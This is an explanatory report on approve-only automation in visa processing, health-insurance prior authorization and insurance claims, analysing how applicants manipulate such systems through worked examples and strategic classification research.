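# Approve-only automation and how applicants exploit it

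## What an approve-only system is and where it is used

In approve-only automation, software may grant a request but may not refuse it. The request can be for a visa, an insurance payment, a loan, a tax refund, or a medical treatment that an insurer has to authorize in advance. The software approves cases that look simple, sometimes within seconds, and sends every other case to a person, who can approve or refuse it. Canada's immigration department has handled part of its visa work this way since 2018, and since 2024 several US states have passed laws that push health insurers toward this approach.

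The automated step in such a system, called an approve-only pathway, either approves an application or refers it to a human reviewer. A referral should not imply a judgment either way. The reviewer considers the application from scratch and may approve or deny it.

In an approve-only pathway, software approves applications without human involvement and, at least on paper, plays no part in refusals. Under full automation the software can also refuse, so an applicant may be turned down without anyone having read the file. With advisory software, a person decides every case using a score or recommendation from the machine, but may barely review the case. In 2022 doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months through an algorithm-based review, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization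 transparency signed into law* (2026), a press release about a new state law.

### Errors and manipulation

A wrongful approval grants an application that does not meet the real conditions, and a wrongful refusal rejects one that does. The real conditions are those in the rule itself, such as a treatment being medically necessary, not the data the software uses to estimate whether they are met. On an approve-only pathway, the software cannot wrongly refuse an application, though a reviewer still can after a referral. The software can wrongly approve one, and no reviewer will see it unless someone has arranged a later check.

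Manipulation means changing the information a system checks without changing whether the applicant actually qualifies. Fraud is illegal manipulation. For example, a city might offer a grant to businesses with at least three working employees, using software that approves any application with three names on the payroll record. An owner with two employees who hires a third to do real work has made an honest improvement. She now qualifies, and the city probably hoped the grant would have this effect. Another owner puts a relative on the payroll for a month with nothing to do. This changes only the record, and if he also signs a false statement about the relative's work, he has very likely committed fraud. The distinction depends on the grant's real condition, since the relative would have counted if the city had cared only about names on a payroll.

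Manipulation can still lead to a correct approval. A doctor might learn that an insurer's software looks for certain phrases and add them to the notes of a patient who needs a scan. The approval is correct because the patient qualified without them. But the same phrases would also work for a patient who does not need the scan, and the software cannot tell the two requests apart.

### Canada's visa models

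The longest-running government example is at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, which describes it in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a set of speaking notes for the minister. The department began in 2018 with two models for online visitor visa applications, one for China and one for India. In January 2022 it updated those models and added a third for all other countries. It has built similar models for spouses and partners, for visitors already in Canada and for some work permits.

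A visa decision has two parts: eligibility, which is whether the applicant meets the requirements of the visa program, and admissibility, which includes security and criminality checks. The visitor visa models approve eligibility only. They test each application against rules from experienced officers and data analysis, and if the file looks routine, they record the applicant as eligible. Routine cases include certain people whom Canada had approved for a visit in the previous ten years. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. If the model does not approve eligibility, the officer assesses that too. The department reported in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the system can assess simple files for eligibility 87 percent faster. A certain percentage of the files that the model would have approved go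 to full human review instead, to check that the model works as it should.

None of the systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. The ban on recommendations is harder to maintain, because an officer who knows that the model did not approve a file may take that as a bad sign. To prevent this, the department teaches officers that a missing automatic approval does not mean the application should fail. A separate tool, launched in 2023, looks for patterns in past cases of confirmed misuse and helps to pick out applications for further verification. As a similar precaution, the department does not show that tool's output directly to the officers who decide individual cases. It is hard to judge whether these measures are enough, because the department's own description gives no figures on how referred applicants fare.

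Some Canadian models decide more than eligibility. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, a public table of its tools, lists two programs in which software gives final approval to some applications. One is the electronic travel authorization, a light form of permission for travelers who do not need a visa. The other is the temporary scheme for people leaving Ukraine. Both are approve-only from start to finish. The visitor visa models are approve-only at the eligibility stage, so if an applicant manipulates the evidence of eligibility, an officer will still review the application, but mainly for admissibility. The table lists who developed the rules for each model but does not include the rules.

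### US state laws on health insurance

American health insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In a process called utilization review, the insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. A finding that it is not is called an adverse determination. Insurers already leaned toward automating approvals before most of the state laws existed. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), from the Kansas Legislative Research Department, cites a survey published in 2025 by the national association of insurance regulators. In that survey, 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical insurance used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12 percent to deny them.

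The state laws restrict denials much more than approvals, but how far they restrict denials varies widely. The successive versions of Texas's SB 815 illustrate the range. As filed, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) only barred insurers' review agents from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. A Senate committee's version of *S.B. No. 815* (2025) banned any use of an automated system to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" an adverse determination. The final act, which lies between the two, forbids review agents to let an automated decision system make an adverse determination "wholly or partly." It covers ordinary algorithms as well as machine learning, applies to health plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026, and exempts administrative support and fraud detection.

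The word "partly" matters because a ban on AI as the sole basis of a denial would let an insurer leave nearly all of the decision to software, as long as a human contributed something. Banning any automated part in the denial prevents most or all of this. But because the legislature removed "suggest" and "recommend," an insurer could still argue that software that only recommends a denial has not partly made it. The Kansas researchers read the act as limiting insurers' AI to administrative support and fraud detection, which is stricter than its wording. The act has no provision on approvals, so it does not stop insurers from using software to make them.

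The first Senate version of Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) also had a "sole basis" rule, but the version that passed replaced it. The act lets AI "participate in decision-making processes" but bars it from issuing an adverse determination until a human review has taken place with a clinical peer taking part. The software also may not override that peer's judgment. Georgia therefore lets a machine contribute to a denial, which Texas appears to forbid. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

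Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) keeps the weaker phrase, letting AI carry out the initial review of a request but forbidding its use as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading one on grounds of medical necessity. A downgrade means treating an urgent request as a standard one or substituting a lower level of care. Under a separate provision, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician, may deny or downgrade a request. The act takes effect on July 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), but the specialist requirement covers only requests made from January 1, 2027.

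Washington comes closest to writing the approve-only pathway into statute. The state legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) provides that "algorithms may be used to process and approve prior authorization requests," but not to deny care for lack of medical necessity without human review. Only a licensed physician or health professional may issue such a denial, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The act also includes the familiar, weaker rule that AI may not be the "sole means" to deny, delay or modify care. It has been in force since June 11, 2026.

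Suppose an insurer's software marks a back operation as unnecessary, and a staff doctor signs the denial after a glance at the screen. Under a bare "sole basis" rule, the insurer can say it complied because a doctor took part. In Texas, the denial looks unlawful because the software made at least part of it. In Georgia, the dispute would be over whether a glance counts as a review. In Washington, the doctor has skipped the evaluation that the statute requires. In Iowa, from 2027, the doctor would have to be a specialist in the right field and sign a written statement of the specific reasons, which would make a quick sign-off difficult.

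Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, find that the insurance laws of 2026 all allow AI to assist but bar insurers from relying on it as the sole basis for denying care. Texas had already gone beyond this minimum in 2025.

None of the four acts requires insurers to have a person review approvals. Washington does set some conditions for AI in prior authorization generally. The software must take account of the individual patient, the insurer must periodically review its performance, and the state insurance commissioner may audit the insurer's policies for using it. But the figures on AI that insurers must report each year concern its share of denials. The act also bars insurers in most circumstances from revoking an authorization, as Washington Senate Democrats explain. Patients need that protection, since few would risk an operation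 if the insurer could withdraw its approval afterwards, but it also means that a wrongful approval will usually stand.

It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that conflict with a uniform national policy, and Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes this risk.

### What Lemonade has said about its claims software

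Lemonade uses fast automated approvals. It sells renters, home, pet and car insurance through an app, and customers file claims by chatting with a bot called AI Jim. A Lemonade post written within weeks of the company's launch described an approve-only design, in which the bot would "either pay claims instantly or call in the human Jim." The algorithms decided only whether to handle a claim automatically.

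The company's later statements are harder to reconcile. Its 2020 filing for a stock market listing described AI Jim as resolving about a third of claims without human intervention, either by paying the claimant or by declining the claim. In May 2021, after a public row over a tweet about "non-verbal cues" in customers' claim videos, Lemonade (2021) wrote that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would. In KTVZ's *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*, a republished CNN story, a spokeswoman responded to a reporter's question about the two statements by saying that AI Jim is a brand name and that not everything under the name is AI. Preset rules handle some matters, such as whether the customer has an active policy or whether the claim is smaller than the deductible, and the bot may reject a claim based on those rules.

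Lemonade's system is therefore not purely approve-only. The company says its machine-learning part cannot decline a claim, but the automated system as a whole can, on narrow factual grounds such as a lapsed policy. This distinction is defensible because checking whether a policy has lapsed takes no judgment, but customers are left to work out which part of the system declined their claim. The Texas act would not treat the distinction in the same way, because its definition of an automated decision system includes any algorithm that uses data-based analytics. However, the act covers only medical findings in health insurance, so it does not apply to Lemonade's property claims.

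By the end of 2025, Lemonade had automated roughly 55 percent of its claims, paying some in as little as two seconds. Its claims bot, AI Jim, passes claims to human experts when it isn't authorized to settle them or when they raise concerns. Lemonade's annual report does not break the 55 percent down into payments and rejections.

### Why refusals get more protection than approvals

The asymmetry usually exists because the two errors harm different parties. A person who is wrongly refused may go without treatment or miss a relative's wedding, while a wrongful approval costs the payer money, a loss it can spread over many customers. This is an ordinary commercial risk, and Lemonade lists the possibility that its algorithms will "overpay claims" next to mispriced policies among the risks to its business.

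Defenders of the rule also give other reasons. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington bill, argued that only physicians should deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm." Lemonade's 2021 post cited bias across communities, and the Canadian department stresses that trained officers remain accountable for every refusal. The insurance laws also stem from distrust. Patients suing UnitedHealthcare, a large US insurer, allege that it overrode their doctors with a model it knew to be wrong 90 percent of the time. A federal court allowed part of the case to proceed in February 2025.

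Incentives are also a good reason to regulate refusals more than approvals. An insurer that keeps the money it does not pay out has a motive to refuse claims, so the law restrains refusals. The same motive leads it to check its own approvals, so a legislature can leave those alone. This reasoning works reasonably well for a private insurer spending its own money. It works less well for a visa office, where there is no payer in the ordinary sense and the public bears the harm of a wrongful approval, or for a benefits agency whose staff lose nothing when the agency overpays.

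Even in insurance, the payer does not bear the whole cost of a wrongful approval, because premiums rise with claims. In medicine, a wrongful approval can also harm the patient. The Kansas researchers cite a federal advisory commission on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which notes that prior authorization can steer care away from experimental or unapproved treatments. The case for protecting people from refusal by machine still stands, because a person denied urgent care is usually worse off than an insurer that has paid for an unnecessary scan. But these objections weaken the assumption that wrongful approvals do too little harm to matter, especially if there are many of them.

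Approve-only systems also draw fewer complaints. A patient who is denied can appeal, and her doctor may complain on her behalf, but nobody appeals an approval. If the software approves a request it should have referred to staff, the applicant has no reason to report the mistake, and the payer will find out only if it checks. Applicants with honest, simple cases get a faster answer, and the insurer or department can keep its staff for difficult cases. But the software responds to how simple a case looks, and some applicants can make theirs look simpler.

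## How a second route to approval changes the errors

An application on an approve-only pathway succeeds if either the software or a human reviewer approves it. Suppose the software approves an ineligible applicant with chance *m*. If it does not, the application goes to a reviewer, who approves it with chance *q*. If the software and the reviewer make their mistakes independently, the chance of a wrongful approval is

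*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

This is never below *q*, the chance with the reviewer alone, because the software can add approvals but cannot take any away.

Having two routes to approval also helps eligible applicants. An eligible person is wrongly refused only if the software fails to approve her and the reviewer then refuses her. If the software approves eligible people with chance *a* and reviewers refuse them with chance *r*, the chance of a wrongful refusal is (1 − *a*)*r*, which is at most *r*.

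### A worked example

A hypothetical office has 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 are ineligible. Reviewers working alone approve 10 percent of the ineligible, or 50 people, and refuse 8 percent of the eligible, or 760. The office then adds software that approves 70 percent of the eligible and 4 percent of the ineligible. The software wrongly approves 20 people and refers the other 480 ineligible applicants to the reviewers, who approve 48. Wrongful approvals therefore rise from 50 to 68, while wrongful refusals fall from 760 to 228 and the reviewers have two-thirds fewer files to read.

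Most offices would accept that trade-off. It prevents 532 wrongful refusals but adds 18 wrongful approvals, so it is worthwhile unless one wrongful approval does as much harm as about 30 wrongful refusals.

Suppose the ineligible applicants, wanting a quick approval, learn what the software accepts, and 60 percent of them pass it. Wrongful approvals then reach 320. If the information spreads and 2,000 ineligible people apply instead of 500, wrongful approvals reach 1,280.

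| | Reviewers alone | Software added | Ineligible applicants learn to pass it | 2,000 ineligible people apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals by software | 0 | 20 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful approvals by reviewers | 50 | 48 | 20 | 80 |
| All wrongful approvals | 50 | 68 | 320 | 1,280 |
| Wrongful refusals | 760 | 228 | 228 | 228 |
| Files the reviewers read | 10,000 | 3,330 | 3,050 | 3,650 |

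Reviewers still stop nine in ten of the ineligible applicants whose files they read, but most ineligible applicants' files no longer reach them. More careful reviewing would no longer help much. At first, reviewers could have brought wrongful approvals back down to 50 by using their spare time to cut their error rate from 10 percent to about 6. Once the software approves 60 percent of ineligible applicants, 300 of the original 500 get through even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

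### When one yes is enough

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organization's structure affects the mistakes it makes. In a polyarchy, one yes is enough, so a project that one firm rejects can still be accepted by another. In a hierarchy, every level has to agree, and a lower bureau passes on only the projects it accepts. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects than a hierarchy does, and also more of the bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 discussion paper of the same title shows that this holds however one defines good and bad. They had market economies and bureaucracies in mind, but an approve-only pathway is also a polyarchy, with software as the first reviewer.

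If each of two reviewers accepts a project with chance *p*, a polyarchy accepts it with chance *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* and a hierarchy with chance *p*². In the example above, a hierarchy would require both the software and a reviewer to approve. It would approve only 120 ineligible applicants, even if 2,000 of them knew how to pass the software. But it would also refuse 3,382 eligible people, more than four times as many as the reviewers alone would, and it would let the software veto applications, which approve-only rules are meant to prevent.

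*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) offers a test for choosing between the two structures. Both accept projects with two yeses and reject projects with two noes, so the choice matters only when the reviewers disagree. If projects with a split verdict are worth accepting on average, one yes should be enough; otherwise, the organization should require two.

On an approve-only pathway, the disagreements that matter are the cases that the software approves and a reviewer would have rejected. When the office first installs the software, this group consists of 532 eligible people and 18 ineligible ones, so the software's decision should prevail. After ineligible applicants learn to pass it, the group contains the same 532 eligible people and 270 ineligible ones. If there are 2,000 ineligible applicants, the group contains 1,080 of them, about two for every eligible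 person. The software is the same and treats honest applicants as it did before, but its approval is now much weaker evidence of eligibility.

The basic model in *Human Fallibility* simplifies by taking the mix of good and bad projects as given and leaving out incentives. Sah and Stiglitz note that the mix depends partly on how likely an organization is to adopt each type of project, and that second reviews become more valuable as bad projects become more common. An approve-only pathway that is easy to fool attracts more ineligible applicants and also lets them skip the second review.

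Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study an arrangement between the two extremes. A human and a machine decide every case separately, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree, so at least one human backs every decision. If the second human in the example is as accurate as the first and errs independently, this rule produces 236 wrongful approvals from the 2,000 ineligible applicants instead of 1,280, and about 480 wrongful refusals, still well below the 760 of reviewers alone. But it takes nearly 16,000 human reviews instead of 3,650, and nobody gets an answer in seconds. Berger and colleagues found that their tree required 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions, but that is relative to a three-person majority vote, not to a pathway that skips the human.

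### When the software and the reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the two checkers make mistakes independently, which is probably wrong, since a file that misleads one may well mislead the other. Without that assumption, the chance of approving an ineligible applicant is *m* + *q* minus the chance that both checkers would approve that applicant. It is therefore at least the larger of *m* and *q*, and at most their sum.

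In the example, the overlap makes little difference to wrongful approvals. With the original software, there are 50 if everyone it wrongly approves would have fooled a reviewer anyway, and 70 if none of them would. The overlap affects wrongful refusals far more. Their number stays at 760 if the software approves none of the eligible people whom reviewers would refuse, and drops to zero if it approves all of them. So an office that assumes independence when mistakes overlap will mostly overestimate how much its software helps eligible applicants.

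Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reach a similar result by adding correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Under a one-yes rule, the committee rescues fewer good proposals as its members' errors become more correlated. When the correlation approaches one, every voting rule gives the same results as a single member. Li and Hai also measured the correlation among 28 language models on four screening tasks, such as checking code and verifying facts. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and repeated runs of the same model had a median of 1.00. An office that used a second language model as a reviewer would probably gain much less than the independence formula predicts.

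Human and model errors overlap less than those of two models, but they do overlap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the errors of human committees and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and model errors are also positively correlated in forecasting, and that prompting models to reason differently from people did not reliably fix this.

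These studies used test questions, not applications from people who wanted a particular answer. An applicant who tailors a file to the software is looking for the software's mistakes, whether or not a reviewer would make the same ones. In the example, once the software approves 60 percent of the original 500 ineligible applicants, there are between 300 and 350 wrongful approvals, however much the software's errors overlap with the reviewers'.

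A referral can also change how reviewers behave. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that independence between a clinician and a model is fragile and disappears when either defers to the other. They cite a randomized trial in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in AI. Canada's immigration department trains its officers against a similar effect from referrals. If reviewers in the example became suspicious of referred files and refused 16 percent of the eligible people among them instead of 8 percent, wrongful refusals would double to 456. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's, and that each hospital count how often both are wrong on the same case. A benefits office or insurer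 could do the same with a batch of files.

### Why the operator may not notice

Once the ineligible applicants in the example learn to pass the software, wrongful approvals are more than four times what they were before it arrived, but an operator watching the usual statistics might think things were going well. The software's approval rate rises from 66.7 to 69.5 percent, which a manager could easily attribute to a good month. The reviewers refuse 180 ineligible people instead of 432, so cheating seems to have fallen. If one in five wrongly refused people appeals, the office now receives about 46 such appeals, down from 152 before it had the software, and none of them will reveal a wrongful approval.

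When 1,500 more ineligible people apply, the change is easier to spot because applications rise by 15 percent and the reviewers refuse 720 ineligible people. The office may still conclude that its reviewers are dealing with the problem, even though the software has approved 1,200 other ineligible people.

Researchers call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting", because a sorter finds out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this feedback when applicants manipulate their data. In its model, a lender announces a rule, and each applicant may change his data by up to a fixed amount to satisfy it. The lender sees the changed data, but the profit or loss on a loan depends on the true data, and the lender learns that profit or loss only for loans it approves.

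The main method raises the threshold by the most that an applicant could gain through manipulation. If a lender wants true scores of at least 600 and applicants can add up to 40 points, it sets the threshold at 640, which nobody with a true score below 600 can reach. Applicants with true scores between 600 and 640 have to manipulate to get a loan. In the model, they add only as many points as they need, so they report exactly 640. Anyone who reports more than 640 must therefore be honest. The lender learns only from these honest reports, because if even a constant fraction of the scores it used were manipulated, its estimates would stay wrong however much data it gathered.

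Harris and colleagues measure success by regret, the lender's total shortfall against the best fixed rule applied to truthful applicants. With the raised threshold, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants, so a hundred times as many applicants produce about ten times the regret. Regret is also multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data, because clean cases become rarer. If applicants can manipulate by half the maximum that the model allows, the exponential part of this factor is about 30 for 10 attributes and about 1,000 for 20.

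When there are too few applicants for that, the lender can approve everyone for a while, observe the outcomes and then fix a rule. Nobody needs to manipulate during the trial period, so all the data are clean. Regret then grows faster with the number of applicants but without the exponential multiplier. This works in the model because the lender's behavior does not affect who applies, whereas a real office known to be approving everyone would soon have a different set of applicants.

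An approve-only office can raise its threshold with less harm to honest people than this lender can, because applicants who fall short go to a reviewer instead of being refused. But both of Harris and colleagues' methods need an outcome to learn from after approval, and not every approval produces one. A loan does, since the borrower either repays or defaults. Repayment is a slow and imperfect signal, since some honest borrowers lose their jobs and some who lied about their income repay in full, but it is close to what the lender cares about. An insurance claim may produce no signal, because a year after an insurer pays for a stolen phone, its records look the same whether or not there was a theft.

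Retraining the software on its own approvals can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would succeed, but the model accepts only the tenth who share a certain feature. Everyone it accepts succeeds, so each retraining strengthens its reliance on that feature, which has no bearing on success, and it never gets outcome data on the other nine-tenths. This happens without anyone manipulating anything. The paper's remedy is to assume the worst plausible outcomes for the people the model did not accept. In a simulated lending market, this did almost as well as training on everyone's outcomes.

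On an approve-only pathway, reviewers fill in much of the information that model was missing, because they judge the people the software did not approve. For insurance claims, the missing information is about the claims the software did approve. If an insurer counts every undisputed payment as correct and retrains on it, successful lies enter the data as examples of honest claims, and the details liars supply start to look like signs of honesty. To detect those lies, the insurer would have to investigate some of the claims its software has already paid.

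## When it pays an applicant to manipulate

The number of paid claims an insurer should investigate depends partly on how many claimants find it worthwhile to lie. Strategic classification is the theory of automated decisions about people who change their data in response to the decision rule. It treats lying as a choice in which people weigh gains against losses. Most of the theory concerns systems that either accept or refuse. Adding a human reviewer behind the software changes those gains and losses far more for eligible applicants than for ineligible ones.

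### The basic model

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper gives the example of a school that wants to admit children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Books are cheap, so parents who hear about the policy can buy hundreds and never open them.

The model is a game in which the institution moves first:

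1. The institution studies past cases for which it knows the correct answer, then publishes a rule that accepts some sets of data and rejects others.
2. An applicant who knows the rule decides whether to change her data from *x* to *y*, at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The institution applies its rule to whatever she submits.

Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains her 2. If the rule already accepts her, she changes nothing. Otherwise, she finds the lowest-cost change that satisfies the rule and makes it if it costs less than 2. The institution's score is the share of applicants for whom its decision matches the correct answer for their original data. If a family gets a child accepted by buying 50 extra books, the school has made a mistake unless the child deserved a place without them. This is true even if the child reads all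 50 and becomes a better pupil, because the model doesn't account for real improvement.

How well the institution can do depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues call costs separable when every set of data has its own price, however the applicant came by it, and a change costs the difference:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*))

Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books costs nothing. (The paper's definition is slightly broader, since it lets the prices of the old and new data come from different functions.)

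With separable costs, the institution can raise its threshold by the most that anyone would fake, as the lender does in Harris and colleagues' model. Suppose a book costs 0.1, so no family will buy as many as 20. If past records show that 60 books is the best cutoff for honest families, the school publishes a threshold of 80. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm does this for any number of attributes. It calculates the cost of each past application, finds the cost cutoff that would have made the fewest mistakes, and publishes a threshold 2 higher.

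Given enough past cases, this comes as close as the institution wants to the best result any rule could achieve against such applicants. It also runs quickly, even when the correct answers follow a pattern that a computer would normally struggle to learn. But the best result may still be poor, because applicants can switch freely between sets of data with the same price. No rule can use the differences between those sets, however informative they were when people were honest.

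Other kinds of cost are harder to handle. If an applicant can choose the least costly of several separable ways to fake, the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is true even if the institution knows the correct answer for everyone and the costs behave like ordinary distances. Accepting one set of data lets in everyone who can reach it at low cost, deserving or not, and the groups let in by different sets overlap, so choosing the best combination can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. The proof concerns the worst case, and a particular office may well have an easier problem.

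Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used the 15 most informative of 60 features and gave each a rough cost, mainly to represent the revenue a spammer would lose by changing it. Removing web addresses or phone numbers had a cost coefficient of 1, because spam without contact details is of little use to the spammer, while adding words or capital letters had a coefficient of 0.1. They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores manipulation. Their algorithm did better once spammers manipulated even slightly, although they had deliberately given it inaccurate costs. A hybrid of the two was often better still.

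Hardt and colleagues used real reviews but calculated the spammers' responses from the model. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs, but provides no evidence that spammers weigh costs and benefits in this way.

### Adding a human reviewer

In Hardt and colleagues' model a rejection is final, but on an approve-only pathway a reviewer may still approve an applicant whom the software did not. The extension to approve-only systems below is this report's own, and its numbers are only illustrative.

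Let *V* be the value of approval to the applicant, *C* the cost of manipulating the data enough to pass the software, *q* the chance that a reviewer would approve her, and *d* the cost of waiting for the reviewer. *C* includes any risk of punishment. If she manipulates, she ends up with *V* − *C*. If she submits honest data and goes to a reviewer, she can expect *qV* − *d*. Manipulation pays when

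*C* < (1 − *q*)*V* + *d*

This holds as long as waiting is worthwhile, meaning that *qV* is at least *d*. If *d* is greater than *qV*, she would rather give up than wait for a reviewer, so she manipulates whenever *C* is less than *V*.

Ineligible people have the most to gain from manipulating, because their *q* is low. In the earlier hypothetical example, reviewers approved 10 percent of ineligible applicants and 92 percent of eligible ones. If they lose nothing by waiting, an ineligible person would spend up to 0.9*V* to avoid the reviewer and an eligible person only 0.08*V*. If refusal were final, both would spend up to *V*.

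Suppose that *V* is 1, the wait is free, and the software approves anyone who scores at least 70, the true cutoff for eligibility. Each point costs 0.05 to fake. An ineligible applicant will spend up to 0.9, enough for 18 points, so anyone with a true score above 52 can pass. To keep out everyone whose true score is below 70, the office has to raise the threshold to 88.

The higher threshold sends many eligible people to the reviewers. An eligible applicant will spend only 0.08 on manipulation, enough to raise their score by 1.6 points, so those who score between 70 and about 86 will wait for a reviewer. If eligible people's scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100, 55 percent of them now go to a reviewer, and the reviewers wrongly refuse 4.4 percent of all eligible applicants. With the threshold at 70, every eligible person would have been approved instantly.

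The ordinary model, in which the software refuses everyone it does not approve, puts the cost on the applicants instead.

| | Software refuses | Software refers to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Most an ineligible person will spend | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Most an eligible person will spend | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Threshold that keeps out everyone below 70 | 90 | 88 |
| What an eligible person with a score of 75 does | Fakes 15 points, at a cost of 0.75 | Waits, with an 8 percent risk of refusal |

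*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost to qualified people of satisfying it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution cannot become more accurate by guarding against manipulation without increasing this burden. In the example, refusing everyone who misses the threshold of 90 gives a burden of 0.33. Sending them to a reviewer instead gives a burden of about 0.05, counting the risk of wrongful refusal as a cost. Much of the difference shifts to the office, in the form of reviewers' time.

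Milli and colleagues criticize earlier work for considering only two extremes, a threshold that ignores manipulation and one that maximizes the institution's accuracy. They argue that the right choice will often lie between them. In the approve-only example, a threshold of 80 would send 28 percent of eligible people to a reviewer, about half as many as a threshold of 88, but it would also let in ineligible people with true scores between 62 and 70. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many such people there are and how much harm their approvals do.

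More careful reviewers give ineligible applicants more reason to manipulate the software. If reviewers approved half of these applicants, it would be worth faking at most 10 points, but if reviewers never made a mistake, it would be worth faking up to 20. Doubling the value of approval, *V*, also doubles the number of points worth faking, from 18 to 36, so an insurer that uses the same threshold for a stolen phone and a stolen car has probably set it wrong for one of them.

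Raising the threshold sends more people to the reviewers, which lengthens the wait and gives everyone more reason to manipulate. If waiting lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.1, an ineligible applicant will fake up to 20 points and the office needs a threshold of 90. Longer waits don't raise either number, because an ineligible applicant facing one would give up on the reviewer anyway. Eligible applicants, however, will fake more as the wait grows. They will fake up to 7.6 points to avoid a wait that lowers their payoff by 0.3, compared with 1.6 points when there is no wait.

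### Classifiers that may decline to decide

In computer science, a classifier abstains when it leaves a case undecided. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, studied abstention with applicants who manipulate. Their classifier can still refuse people, so it is not approve-only. An applicant gets nothing if it abstains, and in the terms used above, *q* and *d* are both zero. The institution loses 1 for each mistake and a fixed amount *c* for each abstention.

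They proved that the option to abstain, used optimally, never leaves the institution worse off. This is almost true by definition, since the institution can always choose not to abstain. They also worked out how abstention affects manipulation in a simple case. True scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and anyone above zero is qualified. The effort of faking a score rises with the square of the distance moved, and *K* is the furthest anyone will move. The classifier accepts scores of at least *T*, rejects those of −*T* or below, and abstains in between.

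If *K* is less than 2 and *c* is less than 0.5, the best choice is to set *T* equal to *K*. Reaching *T* is then not worthwhile for any unqualified person, so none of them manipulates, and the institution's loss falls from *K*/4 to *cK*/4. If *K* is 1 and *c* is 0.3, for example, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

When faking is easy, abstention can increase it. Suppose *K* is 3.5, which lets people move across most of the range. The institution's best threshold is now 2, the highest possible score, and many unqualified people can reach it. They have to move further than they would without abstention, and the average amount of faking by unqualified people roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1.03. Once *K* exceeds 4, everyone can reach any threshold and abstention no longer reduces the institution's loss.

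Qualified applicants manipulate too. Everyone with a true score between zero and *T* fakes a score of *T*, because they gain nothing when the system abstains. The institution's loss does not include what they spend on this. A good reviewer would save them most of that spending, but more of them would then accept a referral, leaving the institution with more cases to review than Alkarmi and colleagues' model predicts.

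### When honest effort pays better

The applicants discussed so far could only fake their qualifications, but some can also change their real situation, like the business owner in the earlier example who hires a third employee to qualify for a grant. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, studied institutions that accept anyone who meets at least one of several criteria. Each applicant picks the criterion that is easiest for her to meet, and meeting it may or may not make her truly qualified.

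An approve-only pathway has much the same structure, since an applicant can succeed through either the software or the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer would visit the business and notice a relative who does no work. If the reviewer decided every application, the owner might make a real hire. Once software approves any payroll with three names on it, adding the relative is cheaper. The pathway then produces a wrongful approval, and the city loses a job that the grant would otherwise have created.

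Ahmadi and colleagues found a fast way to choose the criteria that produce the most qualified approvals with no unqualified ones. If the institution tolerates some unqualified approvals, finding the best set of criteria becomes NP-hard. Most offices do tolerate some, so they should not expect a simple method for finding the best set.

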